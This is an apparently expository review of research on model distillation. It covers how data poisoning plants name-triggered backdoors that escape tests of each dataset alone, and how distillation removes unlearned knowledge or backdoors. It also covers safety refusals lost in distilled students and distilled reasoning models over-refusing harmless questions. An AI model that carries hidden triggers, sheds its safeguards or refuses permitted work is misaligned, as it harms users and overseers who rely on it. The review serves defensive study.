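The first term pushes the two shares to add up to the whole trait on poisoned examples. *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. *a* and *c* represent the student's tendency to stay close to the original model. They have the same effect as adding *a* examples of the task and *c* examples of the trigger, all without the trait. *c* is much larger than *a* because the trigger is a name, which is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so changing the model's response through the name takes a larger change in the name's coefficient.

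At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)t, c·g and n_p(1 − t − g) are all equal, which gives

g = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values the shares are as follows:

| Training data | Task share t | Trigger share g |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 poisoned | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 unrelated (q = 0) | 0.96 | 0.03 |
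| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean (q = 1) | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 400 poisoned, 100,000 clean (q = 1) | 0.003 | 0.21 |

A student trained only on poisoned data associates the trait almost entirely with the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no list of numbers, so the trait does not appear. When clean lists are added, the task also occurs without the trait, so the student has to associate the trait with the name.

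The digit classifier shows this directly. Trained only on the poisoned images, it labelled 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as "7" even without the patch, because it had connected the wrong label with the digits themselves. The activations of two of the German-number students also fit the explanation. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, they moved slightly towards German for every name. In the student trained on the mixture, they moved far towards German for Michael but hardly towards German for other names.

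The regression also predicts a peak when the total number of examples is fixed. With q = 1, the peak is at 50% poisoned, and it moves to a lower percentage as the clean data becomes less similar. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for lists in the same format, so the regression is at best a rough account.

Some results contradict the regression. Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone, although the regression predicts that poisoned examples alone are never enough. It also predicts that more data of both kinds strengthens the backdoor, but the opposite happened when the teacher was a misaligned model. The student gave misaligned answers to Michael 70% of the time after training on about 5,000 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, and only 26% of the time with 150,000 of each. The regression also does not account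 for the optimiser, though Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain SGD.

### Judging a dataset by itself

A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a model on it and looking for unwanted behaviour. Neither this test nor reading the data would reveal a problem in the 5,000 poisoned lists. The 100,000 clean lists would also pass, because they are harmless, but training on both sets together produces the backdoor. The reward-hacking data has the same problem, since training on the poisoned examples alone barely raised misalignment above the untrained model's level.

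Testing the mixture only on ordinary prompts can be just as misleading. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, after which 19–25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. In another version, they added an inoculation prompt to those examples and mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples without it. Misalignment fell to 3–5% on prompts without the trigger but was 49–54% on prompts with it.

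The 0.5B Qwen student in *Inherited or Learned?* may be a related case. It learned the trigger much better when the teacher, rather than people, had written the answers to the clean prompts, perhaps because those answers provided a closer contrast with the refusals.

Some developers distil several specialised teachers into one student. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one teacher had an unintended trait, that teacher's speciality could act as the trigger and the other teachers' answers as the clean data. The student might then show the trait only in that subject, though they have not tested this. They propose that, before mixing the data, developers remove templates and tags that identify which model wrote an answer. This is reasonable, given that removing the names stopped the German answers. It would help less if the trigger were the subject itself, because a developer cannot remove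 the legal content from a legal specialist's answers.

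## When distillation removes a disposition

Distillation can also remove unwanted behaviour. A student learns only what its teacher does on the inputs the developer chooses, so anything in the teacher's weights that those inputs don't use may not be passed on. The earlier network with J = (0, 1), where the student did not change, was a small example.

Distillation should remove a disposition if the teacher does not express it on the distillation inputs, even in its output probabilities, and the student does not already have it.

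### Unlearning followed by distillation

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a particular skill or area of knowledge. A little fine-tuning usually brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether distilling the model after unlearning makes the removal last (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025).

Researchers trained a 100M-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained a 300M-parameter model on arithmetic and tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method trained the models to assign equal probability to every token when given the unwanted material. The language model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about the same as guessing at random from its vocabulary, while its loss on English barely changed. The arithmetic model's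 accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

Each unlearned model then served as the teacher for a randomly initialized student of the same size. The students trained by logit distillation on the original pretraining data, which still included the unwanted material. Including that material did little harm because the teacher's probabilities on it contained almost no information about Korean or multiplication.

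To test how lasting the loss was, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and used the result from whichever restored the skill fastest. For comparison, they also trained models from scratch without that material. Models that had only gone through unlearning recovered the skill quickly. The distilled students took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as the models trained from scratch.

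The quality of the unlearning also mattered. Another method left the arithmetic teacher with 7% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction. The student distilled from that teacher was less resistant to relearning.

### Why random starting weights matter

In another experiment, the teacher was the model that had never been trained on Korean. Two students were distilled from it, one starting from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text. But when trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the teacher. Two models can therefore behave the same and still differ in what a little training would bring out.

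An invented example shows why. Suppose a model's skill in Korean is s × k, where k is the knowledge stored in its weights and s is how strongly the rest of the network uses it. Both start at 1. Unlearning reduces s to 0 but leaves k at 1. A new student starts with small random weights, say s = k = 0.01. The unlearned model's skill is then 0 and the student's is 0.0001, so neither shows any real skill.

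Both models are now trained towards a skill of 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The gradient for s is proportional to k, so s rises quickly in the unlearned model, which reaches a skill of 0.5 in 6 steps. The new student takes 48 steps because the gradients for both of its numbers start out tiny.

#### Damaging only part of the weights

Training a student from random weights took as many steps as the original pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper variant called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The student starts from

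θ = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the original weights to remove. In the invented example, α = 0.6 without noise reduces k to 0.4, and relearning takes 17 steps.

Greater damage made the models more resistant, but repairing them took more computation. With α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models as resistant as those retrained on perfectly filtered data, in 60–80% of the computing time. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

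The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a real model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. They could repair it with only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original training data. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, and to 25%, the same as guessing, with α = 0.6. UNDO still made the removed knowledge harder to recover, but its overall trade-off was no better than that of other methods.

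The full procedure best suits developers who already pretrain small models by distillation, because adding an unlearning step adds little work for them. Many other student models start from pretrained weights, which may already contain what the developer wants to remove.

#### Later tests on language models

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a student that already had the unwanted knowledge, the 7B model Zephyr. The teacher was a 6.9B model whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. After on-policy distillation, the student scored 31.3% on a test of this knowledge, and fine-tuning it on mathematics problems raised the score only to 32.0%. By contrast, a version of Zephyr that had gone through unlearning alone rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

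This test is easier than Lee and colleagues' because mathematics problems do not teach biology. The distilled Zephyr may still hold the knowledge in its weights and, like the formerly bilingual student, recover it quickly if trained on biology.

Distillation can also make forgetting harder to reverse with a prompt. *DUET* (2026) trained a student on a teacher that had been instructed to forget Harry Potter. Telling the teacher to ignore earlier instructions raised its score on questions about the books from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the original model's 40.0. The same prompt raised the student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3, because the student had learned the behaviour in training and didn't depend on an instruction.

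### Distillation as a backdoor defence

Before 2025, most research on cleaning models by distillation concerned image classifiers with backdoors. The usual method distils the suspect network on images that do not contain the trigger.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, distilled a backdoored 18-layer network using only 5,000 clean, unlabeled images. The student was a copy of that network with some weights replaced by random ones, especially in the deeper layers. Distillation reduced the success rate of a standard backdoor from 99.9% to 3.0%, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

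The student's starting weights mattered more for a stealthier backdoor, which an attacker can plant without giving any image a wrong label. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, this backdoor still succeeded 97.1% of the time. Its success rate was 52.7% after an older distillation method that used the backdoored network itself as the student, and 1.8% with Pang and colleagues' partly randomised student.

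Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, studied encoders, networks that turn images into features for classifiers. They first fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on 5% of the clean pretraining images to make a safer teacher. All teachers and students had the same 18-layer design. The table shows averages for classifiers of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects.

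| Encoder | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original backdoored encoder | 75.9% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 68.0% | 21.6% |
| Student starting from the backdoored weights | 69.5% | 27.5% |
| Student starting from random weights | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Student starting from random weights, with some training on clean images first | 68.8% | 15.3% |

The student that started from the backdoored weights ended up with a stronger backdoor than its teacher. The other two students did better, and their remaining attack success is partly due to how Han and colleagues defined it. They counted every triggered image that the classifier assigned to the attacker's class, including images that belonged there. With ten equally common classes of objects, a perfect classifier would therefore score 10%, and these two students scored about 12%. But on images of house numbers, they scored 35%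 and 29%.

Han and colleagues also compared four ways of repairing the teacher. When the student started from the backdoored weights, its average attack success rate ranged from 17.5% to 32.5% depending on the teacher, and its accuracy from 63.6% to 69.9%. When it started from random weights, the attack success rate stayed between 17% and 19%, but accuracy ranged from 53.0% to 70.2%. Accuracy was lowest when they had repaired the teacher by reconstructing the trigger and training against it, and that teacher's student recognised only 19.5% of traffic signs.

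Smaller students can also lose a backdoor. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, distilled a 50-layer ImageNet classifier into an 18-layer one on clean images. Four ordinary triggers worked at least 97% of the time in the teacher and less than 1% in the student. Triggers based on patterns that occur naturally in clean images still worked about 96% of the time in the student. Their success rate fell to zero when the distillation images left out the attacker's target class, but a student that has never learned a class may be unable to choose it for any image.

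The evidence from language models is similar. De Muri and colleagues' code-word backdoor almost disappeared in a student of the same size that started without it, while their triggers made of common words survived. Some defences use a small clean model to teach a larger backdoored one, as in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024). In that case the student already has the backdoor, so training has to overwrite it.

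### Where cleaning fails

A student may be able to learn a trait from its teacher if the teacher's outputs on the distillation data differ from those of an otherwise identical teacher without the trait, even when the trait isn't obvious in them. A teacher that prefers owls can pass on that preference through outputs that contain only numbers, and in De Muri and colleagues' work, the teachers' backdoors showed up as small shifts in probability.

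Distillation removes backdoors with rare triggers more easily than it removes general dispositions, such as the willingness to accept harm in Tang and Yen's experiment. Deleting the obvious examples of such a disposition seldom removes it, but replacing the teacher's answers can.

The dormant backdoor in *Taught Well Learned Ill* is the hardest case for this approach, because it passes to the student through the teacher's outputs on clean images. A developer normally has no clean version of the teacher, so they could not see how its outputs differ from the backdoored teacher's.

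Unlearning the trait before distillation would help only if the developer knew what to remove. Lee and colleagues had examples of the abilities they were removing, Korean and multiplication, but a developer has no examples of a disposition they haven't noticed.

Distillation can also fail to remove a disposition because of the student's starting weights. A student pruned from the teacher may inherit the trait before distillation begins, and a separately pretrained student may have acquired it from its own data. Starting from random weights avoids both problems and makes subliminal learning less likely. UNDO provides less of this protection because its student keeps part of the teacher's weights.

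Further safety training after distillation may not fully correct the student either. When Tang and Yen tried it, training on example answers made their students less likely to avoid harm. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made them more likely to avoid it, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the original model.

### Safeguards that distillation removes

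Refusing harmful requests is also a disposition, and ordinary distillation data seldom includes examples of it. A student that was trained to refuse can therefore lose this disposition even if its teacher is safe.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three smaller students from the same families as their teachers. The students had already been safety-trained before they learned, with LoRA, from harmless Dolly questions, human answers and the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests on two benchmarks. The chat format includes the usual markers between turns, which the plain format leaves out. Students without a teacher learned from the human answers in the chat format.

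| Teacher and student | Benchmark | Before training | Trained without a teacher | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 8B to 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 9B to 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 9B to 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
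| Qwen 7B to 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 7B to 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

Distillation is only part of the cause of the weaker refusals. In three of the six rows, training without a teacher weakened refusals slightly more than distillation in the same format did. Llama's HarmBench result is the clearest sign of additional harm from distillation.

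The plain format did less damage, probably because the tests used the chat format. Training without the chat markers may leave a model's behaviour in chats largely intact, just as the student models in Nief and colleagues' work often showed a preference only when given the system prompt used in their training. Students trained in the plain format also improved less on ordinary instructions.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but their figures do not support this well. When only the student used the chat format, Llama complied with 13.4% of HarmBench requests and Gemma with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, both close to their original rates. The largest losses occurred when both teacher and student used the chat format.

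Distillation can severely weaken safety behaviour in specialised models. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an 8B student only on a 7B medical model's harmless answers. The student then gave unsafe responses to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, up from 46% before training. The teacher's rate was 66%.

#### Training on refusals can backfire

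Including refusals in the distillation data does not always preserve safety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on other jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. After training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The rate for Llama 3 8B rose slightly, but this could have been chance.

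Zhang and colleagues suspect that the more nuanced responses taught the students to engage with sensitive subjects but not where to stop. A language model judged that about a third of o1-mini's responses discussed a sensitive subject while staying within safe limits. Removing these responses reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The students also became worse at mathematics, which suggests that the training had damaged more than their refusals.

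Distilled models can also refuse too much. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for instruction-tuned models. A high refusal rate alone therefore does not show that a student has kept its teacher's judgement about what is harmful.

#### Safeguards that survive further training

A student can seem safe after distillation and still lose its safeguards when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. Shang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7B-parameter teacher whose developers had built safety into its pretraining data and a student of the same size with ordinary pretraining. All the models also received ordinary safety training. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless math problems.

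| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model with safety built into pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary model, no distillation | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Student of a teacher with only ordinary safety training, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| Student of the safety-pretrained teacher, fixed teacher answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student of the safety-pretrained teacher, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% |

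All the students looked safe before fine-tuning, but only those distilled on-policy from a safety-pretrained teacher kept most of that safety afterwards. Shang and colleagues think this worked because the teacher corrected the student's own unsafe continuations, which might never appear in a fixed set of teacher answers. The prompts came from the teacher's safety data, so the student practised the relevant behaviour directly.

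The same small teacher also made larger Llama students safer, though by less. After fine-tuning, the 3B student complied with 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for a 3B model with ordinary safety training, and the 8B student with 11.9%, compared with 16.7%. Even the 1.7B student was no safer than the model without distillation once harmful examples made up a fifth of the fine-tuning data.

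## Whether a smaller student is easier to understand from the inside

If a student's answers don't show what it inherited, a developer might look inside the model instead. A small student has fewer parts to examine. But the common belief that smaller models are more interpretable comes largely from research on decision trees, rule lists and linear models, and even there the results are mixed.

### Where the belief comes from

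*What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) rates small models as highly interpretable and large language models as poorly interpretable. One of the two works it cites for this is *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which gives mathematical proofs about decision trees (which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no questions), linear models (which add up weighted features) and neural networks. In these proofs, one type of model counts as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions.

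In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. No fast general method is known for the other entries.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of this input's features that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder still) |
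| With some features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first question resembles a search for a backdoor's trigger, and it is already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer measure, and an unproven assumption about it, to show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. The general result compares 3t + 3 layers with 9t + 27, so it does not cover a student with half as many layers as its teacher. It also concerns the worst case, and real networks may be easier to interpret.

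By the same kind of measure, a single decision tree is easier to interpret than a collection of trees that vote, according to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025).

Results from experiments with people are less consistent. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants tried to work out what a model would predict and how its prediction would change with a different input. They did better with decision trees than with neural networks on both tasks. Logistic regression, a linear model, was easier than a neural network only on the second task.

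Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden, but its predictions were the same in every version. People were best at anticipating the model's predictions when it had two features and visible weights. However, seeing the weights made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments, so the extra detail had probably distracted people. It could also distract auditors, who need to notice unusual behavior.

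People don't always prefer short explanations. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) collected about 1,000 judgments on pairs of rules. People found longer rules more plausible when they were about poisonous mushrooms or the quality of life in cities, but length made no difference for films or traffic accidents. Among people who understood "and" correctly, the preference remained only for mushrooms. Plausibility is not the same as understanding, though, and most of the studies the paper cites in favour of small models measured how well people could use those models.

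A model's size can matter more than its type in determining how transparent it is. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of features can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### From a tree of depth 5 to 3 billion weights

A decision tree of depth 5 contains at most 31 questions, and any one input passes through at most five of them. A person can read the whole tree. Reading every weight at one per second would take about 95 years for a 3B student and about 250 years for an 8B teacher, so nobody can understand either model by reading its weights.

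Software can test a network's components one at a time, which is faster in a small student with fewer components. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. GPT-2, with 124M parameters, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Its student DistilGPT2, with 82M, has half as many of each. Testing every component takes half as many runs in the student, and testing every possible connection between two components takes about a quarter as many.

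A smaller student can still be too large to trace completely. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, traced complete mechanisms in GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, but did not attempt this for Llama 3.1 8B and its 4B student because those models had too many components.

### Features that share dimensions

If the student is also narrower than its teacher, meaning its layers pass on fewer numbers for each token, each part may be harder to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than the numbers in a layer by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French.

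Suppose a student has only two numbers to represent three features: French, mathematics and cats. It can assign the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the student takes the dot product of the two numbers with the feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Features in the text | The two numbers | Reading for French | Reading for mathematics | Reading for cats |
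|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French and mathematics | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A student can represent three features, here French, mathematics and cats, with two numbers, and this works well as long as the features seldom occur together. If each appears independently in 5% of texts, two or more appear together in only 0.7%. But neither of the student's numbers corresponds to a single feature. The first rises with French and falls with mathematics or cats, and the second rises with mathematics and falls with cats. A teacher with three numbers could use a separate number for each feature.

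The student could also represent French and mathematics exactly and ignore cats. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found both outcomes in a toy model. The model represented only some of the features below a critical width and all of them above it. A narrow student might therefore lose the feature that detects a backdoor's trigger, or keep it mixed with others, where an auditor is less likely to notice it.

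How much superposition hinders an auditor depends on how they read the features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two features stored in one dimension. If the features are rare enough, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance. Linear probes, simple classifiers used to detect a property in a model's activations, have this weakness.

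For a linear readout to recover every possible combination of k active features, a model's width must be nearly proportional to k². As a rough estimate that ignores constants, Ministral 3 14B, with a width of 5,120, could have about 72 features active at once, and the 3B model, with a width of 3,072, about 55. The 3B model is 40% narrower but would lose less than a quarter of this capacity.

Actual measurements don't settle whether small models are harder to read:

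- In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the loss under strong superposition fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. This suggests more interference between features in narrower models.
- Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, trained small transformers with widths of 64, 128 and 256 to translate sentences into formal expressions. The larger models compressed their representations more, so they used less of the space available to them. This measures how evenly the activations spread out, and does not count how many features share a dimension.
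- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still only a hypothesis for large language models.

A unit can respond to several features even without superposition, because a network can keep its features in separate directions that don't line up with individual units. The steering vectors that carried a preference for cats from teacher to student were also directions spread over many units.

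None of these studies compared a student with its teacher. Tools that search for features automatically also need careful checking. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks each activation down into a few active directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

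### How distillation changes a mechanism

Haskins and Adams compared circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, in three pairs of models. The main pair was GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. The others were BERT (109M) with DistilBERT (66M), and Llama 3.1 8B with Minitron 4B, a student that started distillation with 16 of its teacher's 32 layers. Each student had the same width as its teacher, so the study covers shallower students but not narrower ones.

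The main task was to continue a number sequence scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." To find the circuit, the researchers disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations with averages from corrupted sequences. They then measured how much higher the model scored the correct next number than the last number in the text. If this gap shrank by at least 20%, they counted the component as part of the circuit.

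The circuits accounted for most of the behaviour. With everything outside its circuit disabled, GPT-2 kept 81% of its preference for the correct number, and DistilGPT2 kept 80%. With only their circuits disabled, both models slightly preferred the wrong number.

The researchers worked out what each head did from the tokens it attended to and confirmed this by restoring its normal activations in corrupted texts. The table shows how much the preference for the correct number changed when they disabled a head.

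| Role of the head | GPT-2 (teacher) | DistilGPT2 (student) |
|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items earlier in the text | −27.8% | No such head found |
| Detects the numbers | −33.2% | −87.7% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | −41.6% | −72.8% |
| Finds the next number | −34.9% | −77.6% |

The student had dropped one attention-head role and depended far more on the heads that remained. One of its MLPs also seemed to combine the work of two teacher MLPs that calculated the next number. The student had no counterpart to another teacher MLP, which had made the task harder by favouring the last number in the text.

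Similar activations don't establish that two components have the same function. The last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT had an activation similarity of 0.93, but disabling the last MLP reduced BERT's preference by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%.

#### Is the student more fragile?

Disabling one component weakened the preference for the correct number more in the students than in the teachers. The average drop was 12.2% in the GPT-2 student and 3.1% in its teacher, compared with 16.9% and 6.3% for the BERT pair and 2.2% and 0.8% for the Llama pair.

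Part of this difference arises because each student has half as many components as its teacher, so each component matters about twice as much if together they do the same work. The increases were 4.0-fold, 2.7-fold and 2.6-fold, so something else must also contribute. That may not be distillation, since the study included no small models trained without a teacher.

Haskins and Adams warn that students may also cope less well with unusual inputs. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they disabled components inside the models and did not test harder inputs. The students' fragility could help an auditor. Disabling one part of a mechanism may have little visible effect in a teacher with backup components, but the same test on a student is more likely to reveal what that part does.

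#### Does an explanation of the teacher hold for the student?

To compare models without tracing every circuit by hand, Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score. They match each teacher component with the most similar student component and calculate

A = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity between the two components' activations. I_T and I_S measure each component's importance to the task in its own model, scaled so that the most important component has a value of 1. On the number task, the score was 0.98 for the Llama pair, 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.89 for the BERT pair. It was 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student.

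The score can be high despite large differences between the models, because most components matter little to any one task. Suppose a teacher has 100 components, each with a perfectly similar match in the student. Three matter fully in the teacher but not in the student, another three matter fully in the student but not in the teacher, and the rest matter in neither. The score is 0.94 even though the two models depend on entirely different components.

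The actual results show a similar problem. GPT-2 could do two other tasks, continuing a sequence of number words and working out who receives an object in a sentence. DistilGPT2 on average preferred the wrong answer on both, but its alignment scores were still 0.94 and 0.92.

An explanation of the teacher therefore helps in examining the student but can't replace that examination. Three of the four head roles in the table reappeared in DistilGPT2, so an auditor would have known what to look for, but would still have had to find the corresponding heads and measure how much the student depended on them.

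### Training the student to use a known mechanism

A developer can also train the student to use the same mechanism as its teacher. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, did this with an 8B Llama 3 teacher and students of 1B and 3B. They paired heads in the two models that had a similar effect on accuracy when disabled, then trained the student with the loss

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

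The first term trains the student on the teacher's answers. CKA (centered kernel alignment) is 1 when two heads' activations show the same pattern of similarity between inputs, even if the activations differ in size. The sum covers all pairs of heads, and λ sets its weight. Training changed only the student's paired heads, about 11% of all heads in the 3B model.

One task was to remember which object was in which box. The other was to work out where a character believes an object is after someone has moved it while the character was away. The table shows the 3B student's accuracy with all its heads working and with only the circuit's heads.

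| Training of the 3B student | Boxes: all heads | Boxes: circuit only | Beliefs: all heads | Beliefs: circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 70% | 58% | 56% |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 78% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 77% | 75% | 62% | 57% |
| Circuit distillation | 82% | 79% | 65% | 65% |
| Circuit distillation, heads paired at random | 63% | 61% | 49% | 41% |

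The teacher scored 85% on the box-tracking task and 76% on the belief task. The circuit-only results matter most for interpretability. After ordinary distillation, the student's circuit was hardly better at tracking boxes than before, so most of the improvement depended on other heads. After circuit distillation, the circuit alone reached 79%. Restricting training to the circuit's heads was enough to produce about half of that gain.

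The method needs access to the teacher's internals, a circuit that researchers have already identified, and a student that can do the task to some extent. A developer therefore can't use it on a disposition that nobody has noticed, because nobody will have identified the circuit. Pairing heads by their effect on accuracy is also imprecise, since two heads can affect accuracy equally for different reasons.

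### Transparent copies and the inputs they miss

Researchers have long tried to copy neural networks into models that people can read, rather than make the networks themselves easier to read. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik trained decision trees to imitate a neural network's predictions, which is distillation with a tree as the student.

A small decision tree may not be able to capture an ordinary network's logic. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) argues that nothing in normal training encourages a network to be simple enough, so a tree that copies one has to oversimplify. It proposes training the network from the start to favour behaviour a small tree can reproduce.

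The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original. Suppose that 2% of the test inputs contain a backdoor's trigger. A tree that ignores the trigger but matches the original on every other input has a fidelity of 98%. So does a tree that reproduces the backdoor perfectly but differs from the original on 2% of inputs for other reasons. An auditor can't tell from fidelity alone which of these trees they have.

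In general, if F is the fidelity and t is the share of inputs with the trigger, the copy's agreement with the network on those inputs could be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/t

or zero if this is negative. The rarer the trigger, the less a high fidelity guarantees:

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Highest fidelity of a copy that misses the backdoor completely | Fidelity that guarantees 90% agreement on inputs with the trigger |
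|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 99.975% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

The middle row is realistic because one of De Muri and colleagues' three-word triggers was about that rare in Alpaca. If the trigger never occurs in the test inputs, even perfect fidelity provides no evidence about the backdoor.

A small tree is also likely to leave the trigger out. Tree-building methods usually add the question that most improves the copy at each step, and a question about a rare trigger improves it very little. If the trigger is three words long, a question about the first word may barely improve the copy until the tree also includes questions about the other two.

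*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) defines a copy's error relative to a particular distribution of inputs. In the most favourable case it describes, trees of some fixed depth can reach any desired accuracy on any distribution. But different distributions may need different trees, so a tree that is accurate on ordinary prompts may be wrong on prompts with the trigger.

People may not be able to infer what the distilled copy leaves out. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites an experiment in which people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how a recommendation system worked.

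The inputs on which the copy fails to match the original may be more informative than the copy itself. The tree in the example ignores the trigger, so it disagrees with the network only on inputs that contain the trigger, and reading those inputs could expose the backdoor. A real copy of a language model would also make many ordinary mistakes, which could hide the important cases.

### Language models built from named concepts

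A small decision tree cannot replace a model that writes text, but researchers can build part of the explanation into the language model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Steerling-8B. Just before the output layer, it represents its input partly in terms of concepts that people can understand. The Guide Labs team compiled more than 33,000 of these concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The score of each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see which concepts favoured it and strengthen or suppress them.

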